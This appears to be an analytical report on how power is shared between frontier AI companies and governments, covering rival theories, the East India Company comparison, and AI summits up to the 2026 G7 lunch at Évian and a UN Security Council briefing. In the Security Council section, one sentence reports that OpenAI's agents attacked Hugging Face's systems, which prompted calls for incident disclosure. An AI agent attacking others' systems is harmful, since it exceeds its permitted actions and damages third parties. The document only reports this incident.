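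ECAEF also counts the EU's softening of its AI Act, which it blames on competition and American lobbying, as a case of states "asserting primacy" over private AI governance. If governments show their primacy both by coercing companies and by giving in to them, no outcome could count against ECAEF's claim.

A better defence is that a threat also influences companies that never receive it. ECAEF says that a government need not win in court, because what happened to Anthropic will affect every later negotiation. Lindblom made a similar argument about officials who anticipate how business will react, and the claim that companies anticipate governments is just as hard to verify.

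Some evidence for state control does not rely on unspoken threats. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler describe how Apple tried to keep its access to both the American and Chinese markets by moving part of its supply chain to India and Vietnam. The Trump administration still reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States. Bremmer concedes that the administration's policies on trade, immigration and science often went against what its technology backers believed in. AI policy is a poorer test of who is in charge, because OpenAI and Google welcomed the administration's light approach and so both sides wanted the same thing.

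### Power that moves in both directions

Singh and Reuel, who deny that one side must lose whatever the other gains, sort the dealings between states and AI companies by who acts and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. That gives four modes, and they offer a case for each:

- **A state strengthens companies.** In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure.
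- **A state weakens companies.** The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess the risks they create and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The AI Act adds duties for those who build and use AI systems.
- **A company strengthens a state.** The Chinese lab DeepSeek censors what its models tell users about the Tiananmen Square protests and Taiwan, as government policy requires, and Chinese surveillance systems reportedly use its technology.
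- **A company weakens a state.** Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the American election of 2016. Russians also used it to get round their own government's control of the news, and Russia banned it in 2022.

The Facebook case fits the argument poorly because Meta, its owner, did not run the Russian campaign. The episode mainly shows one state using a company's platform against another. Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether such companies undermine states deliberately or merely provide the means. Stargate also fits poorly. Singh and Reuel credit the $500 billion to the US Department of Energy in one passage, but the money was to come from private investors, and the government mostly supplied its endorsement and lighter rules.

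Whether a state and an AI company can both gain power at once depends on what power means. In a Bloomberg column that ThePrint also published as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Mukunda argues that "power is zero sum", so everyone can become wealthier but not everyone can become more powerful. That is true if power means rank or getting one's way in a dispute, but not if it means capacity. DeepSeek can gain a customer by helping the Chinese police watch more people, and both can then do more than before. The people under surveillance lose, and rival states may lose too. Such shared gains often come at someone else's expense, which a framework with only two actors leaves out.

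The four modes also don't show how the overall balance of power is shifting, because every event fits at least one of them and Singh and Reuel offer no measure for adding the events up. They suggest that later studies could compare AI companies' revenue with national GDP, but that would compare sales with value added. They also point out that effects can reverse, since a government that strengthens itself with a company's surveillance tools may come to depend on them. Still, they present the scheme as a foundation for later work, and it keeps observers from assuming that every new subsidy or contract moves power from one side to the other.

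Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that states and companies hold different kinds of power, which may make it impossible to calculate how much has passed from one to the other. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, while companies make many of the decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. His evidence includes the Global Digital Compact, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2024. Governments committed to making their technology laws comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. Chesterman makes this argument in a review of a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. He objects that Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times, although the states and companies that hold power may have little incentive to use that power for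 a common end.

A sceptic could say that carmakers also decide what to build and when to sell it, yet they are not considered rivals of the state. Governments leave such decisions to private firms and can set limits when they choose. Chesterman's essay suggests two replies. First, when the Trump administration arranged in 2026 to examine frontier models before their release, participation was voluntary and the testing method was classified, unlike a published crash test. Second, large parts of the economy now depend on AI companies' success, so a government that could intervene may not want to.

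### Owners rather than companies

Discussions of what "the companies" want can overlook who makes the decisions. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the essays in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, points out that many technology companies issue two classes of shares. This lets a founder keep control as outside investors buy in, and so pursue political aims at the expense of profit.

Musk's time in government shows how far the interests of an owner and a company can diverge. Protesters urged people to boycott Tesla, his car company, and by early April 2025 its market value had fallen by nearly half from its December 2024 peak. Analysts at JPMorgan blamed his political role, which a board that cared only about Tesla's profits would have wanted him to give up.

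Starlink, meanwhile, benefited. Erin Lockwood, another contributor, writes that the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license the service while DOGE was cutting foreign aid. Lesotho assured American officials that it would grant a licence in exchange for goodwill. Both governments were dealing with Elon Musk, who owned the supplier and also had influence over their aid.

An owner with access to a government's computers may be able to act without persuading anyone. According to court documents cited by Alina Utrata in the same collection, DOGE staff could read and alter the Treasury code that controls payments such as tax refunds. Utrata adds that technology firms might threaten to disable the government systems they host, though she gives no case of a cloud company making such a threat. Amazon's cloud business claimed more than 6,000 government agencies as customers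 in 2020.

Musk's authority in Washington came from the president, however, and the two men fell out in public within days of Musk leaving his government post at the end of May 2025. Taggart and Schindler conclude that recent events have shown the technology billionaires to be "anything but independent from the US state". Lockwood accepts that the president's whims and Tesla's customers limited what Musk could do, but argues that he had already done much of the damage by then and had needed no government post to interfere in Ukraine.

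The owner-centred view fits some frontier labs better than others. Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. But Demis Hassabis runs a unit of Alphabet, and Anthropic's seven founders share their controlling vote, so neither lab has a single owner who could act as Musk did. Drezner's own essay in *Oligarchic sovereignty* offers a version that may apply to more labs. He argues that material self-interest does not fully explain what technology billionaires do. Many of them believe that they alone take a long enough view to protect humanity from extinction, and several have funded research institutes on the subject. If he is right, the beliefs of a lab's leaders may predict its politics better than its financial interests do.

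### The East India Company

Critics of technology companies often cite the British East India Company, which Mukunda uses as a warning. This private firm had courts and an army whose soldiers swore their oath to the company rather than to the Crown. Its charter gave it a monopoly on all British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, according to DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, and by the mid-eighteenth century it was conquering provinces of the Mughal Empire. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Mukunda writes in ThePrint that it then raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

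No AI lab has such powers or a charter that keeps competitors out of its market. The nearest modern attempt at a charter came in 2021, when the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies levy taxes and set up courts and school districts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. The plan met such hostility that he soon backed down, as Atal and colleagues recount.

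The labs do not have armies, but the historian William Dalrymple thinks that technology companies are merging with the state's, according to Common Dreams' summary of his 2026 *New York Times* essay. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. Dalrymple says this puts them ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in the East India Company in one way. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, because a reserve officer answers to the army's chain of command, while the East India Company's soldiers answered to the company.

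The comparison is closer when it comes to buying support in the legislature. Dalrymple says that about 40% of members of Parliament were shareholders. Mukunda's figure for the 1770s is lower, "nearly a quarter", even though it also includes members who were paid by the company. The two may be describing different years. Neither figure shows how those members voted.

Parliament put the East India Company under a government board in 1784 and ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813. After the rebellion of 1857, Dalrymple writes, the government feared that the company's greed would lose Britain its most valuable colony. The Crown took over in 1858, and the company closed when its charter expired less than two decades later. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", but in this case 93 years passed between the grant of Bengal's taxes to the company and its nationalisation.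 A modern government that wanted to restrain an AI lab would not face a private army, but it would also have no expiring charter to use in bargaining.

The East India Company was also unusually durable. Drezner notes in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while only a fifth of the list of largest economies had changed. A lab that leads the field today may lose its place before any government has to confront it.

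The East India Company precedent cannot settle the larger argument because every camp can cite it. The company governed an empire, which fits Bremmer's argument. It was also an instrument of the British Crown, and *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025), in the Indian magazine The Week, argues that firms such as Nvidia are becoming instruments of American policy in the same way. The Crown granted the company a monopoly and ended up with an empire, which is consistent with Singh and Reuel's account of mutual gain. Some members of Parliament held shares in the company, a fact that anyone who thinks owners matter more than companies could cite.

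### What would favour each view

Much of what has happened so far fits more than one of these views. The observations below would separate them better.

| View | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are powers in their own right | A lab changes a foreign government's policy although its home government opposes the change | Labs get their way abroad only when Washington backs them |
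| States are in charge | A government overrides a lab on something the lab cares about, and the lab complies | A lab refuses its own government, wins in court and keeps most of its business |
| Power moves in both directions | Government support lets a lab do more and also gives the state more control over it, with results that vary by country and issue | One side gains in nearly every dealing, whatever the country or issue |
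| Owners matter more than companies | A lab changes its political course when control changes hands, or acts against its commercial interest because its owner wants it to | Labs with very different owners ask governments for the same things, and go on asking after their founders leave |

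## What happened when AI executives met heads of state?

Heads of AI companies have attended international summits since 2023. At first, governments invited them to meetings about AI. In June 2026 about a dozen executives joined the G7 leaders at a summit that also dealt with Ukraine, Iran and world trade. In September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

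The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The companies attended as guests and did not sign it. Several labs agreed with a smaller group of governments that state bodies should help test new models before release, but took on no legal duty to hand over a model.

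Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework that said which severe risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its limits. The companies set the limits themselves, and no government could penalise a company for breaking its promise.

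The Paris summit of February 2025 produced three statements, on access to AI, its effects on workers and its military use. The United States and Britain signed none of them, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity and said too little about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation". Only 26 of 60 countries accepted the statement on military AI. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made further voluntary commitments to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

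### The lunch at Évian

France held the G7's rotating presidency in 2026. Five days before the lunch, the French presidency released a guest list that included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron had invited Altman personally, Constantin (2026) reported from CNBC in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*. Heads of AI companies had never before joined a G7 working session, according to the G7 Research Group (2026), a University of Toronto team that studies the summits.

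Reports disagree about how many executives came to the lunch on 17 June. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) counts 11 chief executives, The National (2026) says France invited 12 technology leaders, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) refers to "more than a dozen". The press reports name twelve companies:

- **United States:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (though it is based in London), Meta and Salesforce
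- **France:** Mistral
- **Canada:** Cohere
- **Germany:** Black Forest Labs
- **Britain:** Synthesia
- **Italy:** Domyn
- **Japan:** Sakana AI
- **India, a guest of the G7:** Sarvam AI

Every G7 country therefore had at least one company present. Some of the twelve companies are not frontier labs. Synthesia, for example, makes video-generation software. It is unclear who represented Sarvam, since The National named Vivek Raghavan as the expected representative but Exame (2026) lists Pratyush Kumar.

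Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. The leaders of the G7's guest countries also took part. The session lasted more than two hours. According to Axios, Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. Macron sat across the table, between Amodei and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce.

Several executives also had separate meetings with Macron. Amodei, Altman and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, each posed with him in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister normally sits.

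The lunch's official theme was the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. The French presidency's briefing also listed infrastructure, networks and regulation, according to Exame. But the guests were also thinking about an American order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had switched both models off worldwide five days earlier to comply. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told POLITICO that the lunch did not address the order "head-on". Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Both accounts can be true if Macron spoke in general terms or outside the lunch.

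### What the executives asked for

The lunch was closed to the press, so some executives' remarks are known with more confidence than others. Altman's request is the best documented because OpenAI gave reporters his words. He asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing AI, provide impartial expert analysis of its capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He also told the leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

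Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that creating standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", Axios reported. By his account, the forum would affect which countries could use American models as well as how companies tested them. Lehane also said that governments and labs were "coalescing" around the idea, which was his own company's proposal. The other companies did not immediately answer Axios' questions about the discussion.

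Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together as authoritarian governments develop their own AI. The Axios reporter says he confirmed this remark but does not say with whom.

Two unnamed people told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis both called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Only one of them gave details of Amodei's requests, saying that he wanted the coalition to cover structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and that he wanted countries to cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Anthropic declined to comment.

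Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Axios quotes him directly but again doesn't say who confirmed the words. He presented the idea as one that everyone had been talking about, so he may have been endorsing an existing proposal.

Mensch was less enthusiastic about American leadership. He told POLITICO that a company could make itself unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them", and that American firms tended to offer to set standards at home and export them. He said he had argued at the lunch for keeping supply chains interdependent, because that would make the new economy more stable. Mistral competes with the American labs, so he has a commercial reason to oppose rules they might shape, and they have one to favour such rules.

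Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, a reference to China's position as the second major AI power. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought the group could most realistically agree on shared standards.

The leaders had requests too, mostly for Washington rather than the executives. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with the American government. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, that the leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme through which governments or companies in other countries could get access to advanced American models.

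Unnamed sources told CNBC that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC. Financial Express reported that Carney spoke publicly of the need to depend less on a small number of AI providers. The two views are compatible.

### What the leaders adopted

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, according to *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026). The statements' subjects included cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking. One concerned children's safety online, but none was devoted to frontier AI.

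Frontier AI appears in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to further discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs, and to coordinate with financial supervisors and representatives of financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice, and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

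The statement contains no international forum, standards body or testing standard, and no promise of access to American models. Its paragraph on frontier AI mentions companies only as one of the groups that finance officials should consult. Elsewhere, it mentions the risk of "technology leakage" in strategic sectors, its closest reference to the chip policy that CNBC's source attributed to Amodei, but it does not mention chips or China.

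The executives had lunch with the leaders on the summit's final day. Officials had already spent months negotiating the texts, so anything the executives proposed at the lunch was unlikely to change them. A company could still have influenced the texts earlier through its ordinary contacts with governments.

Macron announced more than the leaders had put in writing. He said they had agreed to build a "platform" where democracies could discuss AI's risks, share information about security and set common standards, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. The platform resembles Altman's forum, although Macron did not say that the United States would lead it. It also resembles earlier G7 work. France and Canada had backed a Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, hosted at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On 29 May, nearly three weeks before the lunch, G7 digital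 ministers had agreed to further talks on a shared understanding of how to assess AI risks, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*.

The ministers had prepared the children's statement at the same meeting, where they agreed on principles covering AI chatbots, age checks and safer design. In their later call, G7 (2026), the leaders said that recommendation systems "should" favour age-appropriate content. Exame describes child safety as a personal priority of Altman's. But the British government had already consulted the public on restrictions for under-16s, and Macron wanted a social media ban for younger children, so the subject could have reached the agenda without him.

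### What followed the lunch

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he and his G7 counterparts had discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. Carney had suggested something similar the previous week, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Nobody had launched or announced the new board, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

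Finance ministers and central bank governors from the G7 met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister said the group intended to run tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials rehearse their response to an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not set a date for the exercises.

Digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on Évian. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the Japanese government's translation of the chair's statement, which calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them. The statement lists a dedicated high-level group only as one option for improving coordination among the G7's existing groups. The ministers preferred to draw on work already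 under way at the OECD, at international standards organisations and in a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, and developers would cooperate voluntarily.

One of the existing schemes is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Developers report publicly on how they follow its code of conduct, but reporting is voluntary. Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 had done so under a revised version by October 2026. More organisations may belong to the process than have reported. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing *Le Monde*, says 56 more companies joined in May 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral.

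### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The other speakers included Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. The Council can invite outsiders to brief it, but they cannot vote. It first met to discuss AI's risks in 2023.

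Altman told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions and cooperate internationally. Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reported that he also said labs were not necessarily locked in a race and that companies had slowed down on their own before.

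Amodei made more detailed proposals. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate AI models and verify that states were keeping their promises, common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He was speaking at the UN, where China has a veto, but at Évian he had reportedly proposed a trade in chips that excluded China. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can restrict trade with each other and still agree to ban a weapon.

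OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Delangue's company, Hugging Face, that summer, and he called for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also told the Council the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few companies and everyone else. He proposed open-source models as the remedy, and Hugging Face's business is built on distributing them.

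Bengio said governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because the race results from choices the companies make. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to set binding international rules instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

The Council's members disagreed about how to respond, and neither Reuters nor dpa-AFX reported that they adopted anything. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States has a veto, so the Council could not have passed a binding resolution if his government opposed it.

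Six days after the briefing, the heads of large AI companies signed the White House commitment with Trump. The table lists the signing alongside the international meetings.

| Date and place | Host or chair | Companies' formal role | Output | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Britain | Guests; some joined an understanding on testing | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No |
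| May 2024, Seoul | South Korea and Britain | 16 signatories | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No; the commitments were voluntary |
| February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Guests | Three statements, none signed by the United States or Britain | No |
| February 2026, New Delhi | India | Guests and participants in voluntary commitments | Promises on usage data and multilingual testing | No |
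| 17 June 2026, Évian | France | Guests | No separate text from the lunch; the leaders' statement set tasks on AI | Not legally; the leaders gave tasks to their own officials |
| 23 September 2026, UN Security Council | France | Witnesses, whom the UN calls briefers | No reported resolution or statement | No |
| 29 September 2026, White House | United States | Signatories | Commitment on internal controls and audits | Not legally; the text calls itself "morally binding" |
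| 20 October 2026, G7 digital ministers, online | France | None listed | Chair's statement on the security of frontier models | No |

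## What does a seat at a summit show about power?

A seat at a summit shows that whoever sent the invitations wanted the guest there. Commentators on Évian have given at least five explanations for why: the leaders may have recognised the companies as near-equals, needed information that governments lack, used the executives for display, given the companies a privileged chance to lobby, or been unable to keep promises about AI without them. More than one may be right, but each has different implications for who invites, who signs, whose wording survives and who can be excluded.

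### The legal position of a guest

The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or voting procedure. Its leaders adopt texts by agreement, and those texts are not legally binding. The executives at Évian therefore had nothing to vote on, and having lunch with presidents did not give their companies any new standing under international law. Companies have rights under that law only where states grant them, as in investment treaties that let foreign investors take their host governments to arbitration.

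The G7 leaders' description of their statement on growth shows how the summit's participants ranked. They called it the outcome of discussion between members, "benefiting from productive exchanges of views with partner countries". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported it as partners, but nobody asked the companies for their support.

Business can hold a formal vote in an international body. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919 to set labour standards, each member state sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote separately, and a labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the total, so they need allies with just over another twelfth to block a convention. Governments have half, so they cannot pass one alone.

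An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, and an employers' delegate represents a country's employers in general rather than one firm. Still, employers' power there is documented. In 2012 they disputed that an ILO convention protected the right to strike and would not agree on which countries' cases the annual conference should examine, so the responsible committee examined no cases for the first time. No executive at Évian had a comparable way to block the leaders' work.

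### Five explanations and the Évian record

| Explanation | Invitations and agenda | Signatures and wording | Who can be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition as near-equals | Companies attend by right and can add items | They sign beside the leaders and can hold up a text | No leading lab |
| Consultation | Leaders choose guests for their knowledge | Leaders alone sign, but the text reflects what they learned | Firms with no special knowledge |
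| The host's display | The host picks guests who suit its aims | Wording matters less than publicity | Anyone the host does not want in the picture |
| Access for lobbying | Companies seek the seat and bring requests | Their proposals appear in later decisions | The companies' critics |
| Practical need | Leaders invite the firms that must carry out a promise | Those firms make matching commitments | No firm whose refusal would defeat the promise |

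The Axios article in Ya Libnan and the Brookings commentary treat the companies as near-equals of states, mainly because of how the leaders received the executives. Brookings adds that the executives presented themselves as indispensable partners rather than petitioners.

The record only weakly supports the idea that the executives attended as the leaders' peers. Macron's office chose the guests and the theme, and only the leaders adopted texts. Mukunda, who describes the executives as peers, acknowledges in ThePrint that they came by invitation, though he warns that "the invitation could one day run the other way". Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The more natural reading of his words is that governments should govern, though Brookings thought he sounded prepared to govern if nations would not.

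Even a full seat at the G7 brings limited leverage. Britain reportedly lobbied Washington to restore access to Anthropic's newest models, but Washington refused, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Vrcholný pracovní oběd šéfů AI firem a lídrů ekonomicky vyspělých zemí G7*.

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, attributed the session to gaps in the leaders' knowledge. Writing the day before the lunch, he argued that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all of them by exposing weaknesses in their cybersecurity. Bloomberg also reported that leaders wanted to learn about the latest technology and its threats.

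That would explain why Macron invited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it explains less well why he invited Synthesia or Salesforce, which are not frontier labs. Leaders who mainly wanted information would also have had good reason to invite independent scientists, as the Security Council did with Bengio in September, and to ask their questions before officials drafted the summit's texts.

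Kirton suggested that the executives could also use their expertise to tell Trump that he could not secure American networks, stay ahead of China or protect children without help from other G7 members. If that was the plan, the other leaders wanted the executives to lobby him on their behalf.

The guest list makes more sense as a display by the host. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that every G7 member had a company at the lunch, and takes this as a sign that the members other than the United States want to depend less on American technology. Al Jazeera's *بلا تفويض أو انتخابات* interprets Mensch's invitation as a sign that European governments want to promote Mistral as an alternative to the American labs.

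French officials said in a background briefing that the lunch was also meant to promote regulation and a ban on social media for children under 15 or 16, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A globális gazdasági egyenlőtlenségek és a digitális szabályozás lesz fókuszban* (2026). They expected tense arguments with Trump. They had also invited the leaders of several emerging economies so that the G7 would not look like a club of industrial powers opposed to other countries. Campaign groups accused France of leaving out climate change to avoid annoying Trump.

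Attracting investment may have been another motive. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) describes Macron's long effort to win over technology leaders and make France a centre for AI. It gives the example of Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investor SoftBank, whom Macron persuaded to set up data-centre operations. Son was not among the reported guests, so Macron did not need a G7 lunch to win that investment.

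But a host cannot control how others interpret the display. Hospodářské noviny, a Czech business daily, called the scene the summit's real output and a sign of Europe's weakness.

The lunch also gave the executives a chance to lobby. Brookings, whose donors include Google and Meta, calls their proposal for common standards "obviously self-serving", because conflicting national rules would break up their market. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thought companies could use the summit to shape voluntary commitments before binding rules emerged, according to Traders Union's *G7 summit brings AI chiefs into policy talks on sovereignty and security*. She said the companies seemed to expect agreements on young people's safety and on cyber and biological risks that might become a global baseline. The Next Web reported that no binding commitments had emerged.

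One phrase in the leaders' texts resembles a company's request. Bitter quotes their agreement to "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in how they assess AI models. Altman had asked for "globally accepted standards for testing" and "expert and impartial analysis". But he spoke only after officials had negotiated the texts, and common standards are a routine aim of G7 ministers. The resemblance therefore does not show that the lunch changed anything, though it is a reason to look into OpenAI's earlier contacts with the negotiators.

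The remaining explanation is that governments cannot keep promises about AI without the firms that build it. Infobae argues that heads of state now need the industry's backing to make credible commitments, and Brandt says governments need at least its cooperation.

A government can need a company to comply without needing its consent. When a government limits car emissions, for example, it relies on manufacturers to redesign their engines, but they don't have to agree to the limits. Consent matters more when a government has no legal authority over a firm or cannot check what the firm does. Practical need therefore better explains why Italy or Japan would want Anthropic at the summit than why the United States would. Five days before the lunch, the US government had obliged the company to withdraw two models without needing its consent.

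The 2024 Seoul summit fits this explanation well because sixteen companies made commitments there, whereas at Évian the leaders gave tasks to their own officials. Some useful measures don't require a summit. An article from City St George's describes a proposal by the researchers Garcez and Percy for certifying AI systems, reporting incidents and writing assurances into contracts along the supply chain. Governments could begin through their own purchasing rules, without a deal among the G7.

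### What followed the 2011 summit at Deauville

By Kirton's count, Évian was only the second G7 summit in 52 years at which leaders met private-sector guests in a formal session. The first was at Deauville in May 2011, when the group included Russia and was called the G8. France also hosted that summit, and President Nicolas Sarkozy had put the internet on the agenda.

Sarkozy asked the industry to hold a forum, the e-G8, in Paris before the summit. In *Opening of the eG8 Forum* (2011), he said he hoped Paris would become "the capital of the Internet for a few days". Six executives then met the G8 leaders for an hour, according to the e-G8 Forum. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google.

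They mostly asked for restraint in regulation. The e-G8 Forum's summary of one session urged leaders to look for technological solutions before regulating. IP-Watch (2011) reported that executives were highly sceptical of regulation at the closing session, which was supposed to settle the delegation's message. Fox Business' *Google, Facebook Warn on Internet Rules at E-G8* found few concrete recommendations and mostly vague conclusions. At Deauville, Zuckerberg told the leaders that excessive regulation would not work, and Schmidt warned against "premature regulation", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook founder Zuckerberg tells G8 summit*.

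The G8's *Deauville Declaration* (2011) calls the internet "essential and irreplaceable" for commerce but also warns of threats to privacy and intellectual property. The forum's effect on the declaration "seems slim", according to a press article reposted by the blog Tech News Buzz (2011). The leaders had called for legislation in many areas and had not adopted Schmidt's preference for technical remedies over anti-piracy laws.

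Eight months after the industry's delegates met the G8 leaders, one major policy decision went against the industry and another went in its favor. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the data protection law that became the GDPR, under which regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In the same month the US Congress shelved two anti-piracy bills after Google, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites protested and urged their users to complain. The industry got what it wanted on those bills through a public campaign at home.

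One earlier case is too few for a base rate, and other prominent guests add only a little evidence. In November 2011, Bill Gates presented ways to pay for development, including a tax on financial transactions, to leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies. The leaders noted his options but didn't commit to any. At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, Pope Francis asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. As a head of state, he had more formal standing than any executive, but the leaders endorsed responsible military use of AI instead. The four AI summits before Évian also produced no legal duties for the companies.

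In these few cases, famous guests rarely got a specific request adopted at the summit. The comparison cannot rule out slower effects, and summits seldom create legal duties, no matter who attends.

The wording of a summit text can still matter. Kirton's group finds that G7 members complied with 74% of their past commitments on AI and quantum technology, and with 91% of the digital commitments made in Canada in 2025. Compliance does not show that the summit caused the action, since governments often promise what they already intend to do. But a company that got its wording into a text would have a fair chance of seeing governments act on it.

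### How a seat can create influence

A seat at a summit gives a company power most directly by letting it influence the agenda. An official may shelve a proposal that arrives by post, but would find it harder to ignore one that the president heard in person. If ministers then spend the autumn on common testing standards, they have less time for issues such as legal liability, regardless of who first suggested the standards. At Évian the leaders also asked finance ministers to consult technology companies, which gave the industry another opportunity to be heard.

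Personal ties can matter as much. An executive who has met a chancellor may find it easier to reach her office when a bill causes problems for the company. But contact with officials can also hurt a company. Exame cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington restricted Anthropic's models after a call with Amodei had deepened the administration's distrust of the company.

A seat also gives a company status, which probably matters most to the smaller ones. Altman can get a meeting with most governments anyway, but for Domyn or Black Forest Labs, an invitation to lunch with the G7 is a sign of official approval that they can show to investors and to ministries choosing a supplier.

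These effects are difficult to measure because hosts tend to invite companies that already matter. If a guest later gets what it wants, the cause may be whatever earned it the invitation. One could check this by comparing guests with similar companies that did not attend. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were not among the reported guests, though each has something that governments want. The clearest reported case of corporate influence around the summit involved one of these three, Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic. According to Exame, the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Amazon had influenced how Washington applied the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

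### Who was missing

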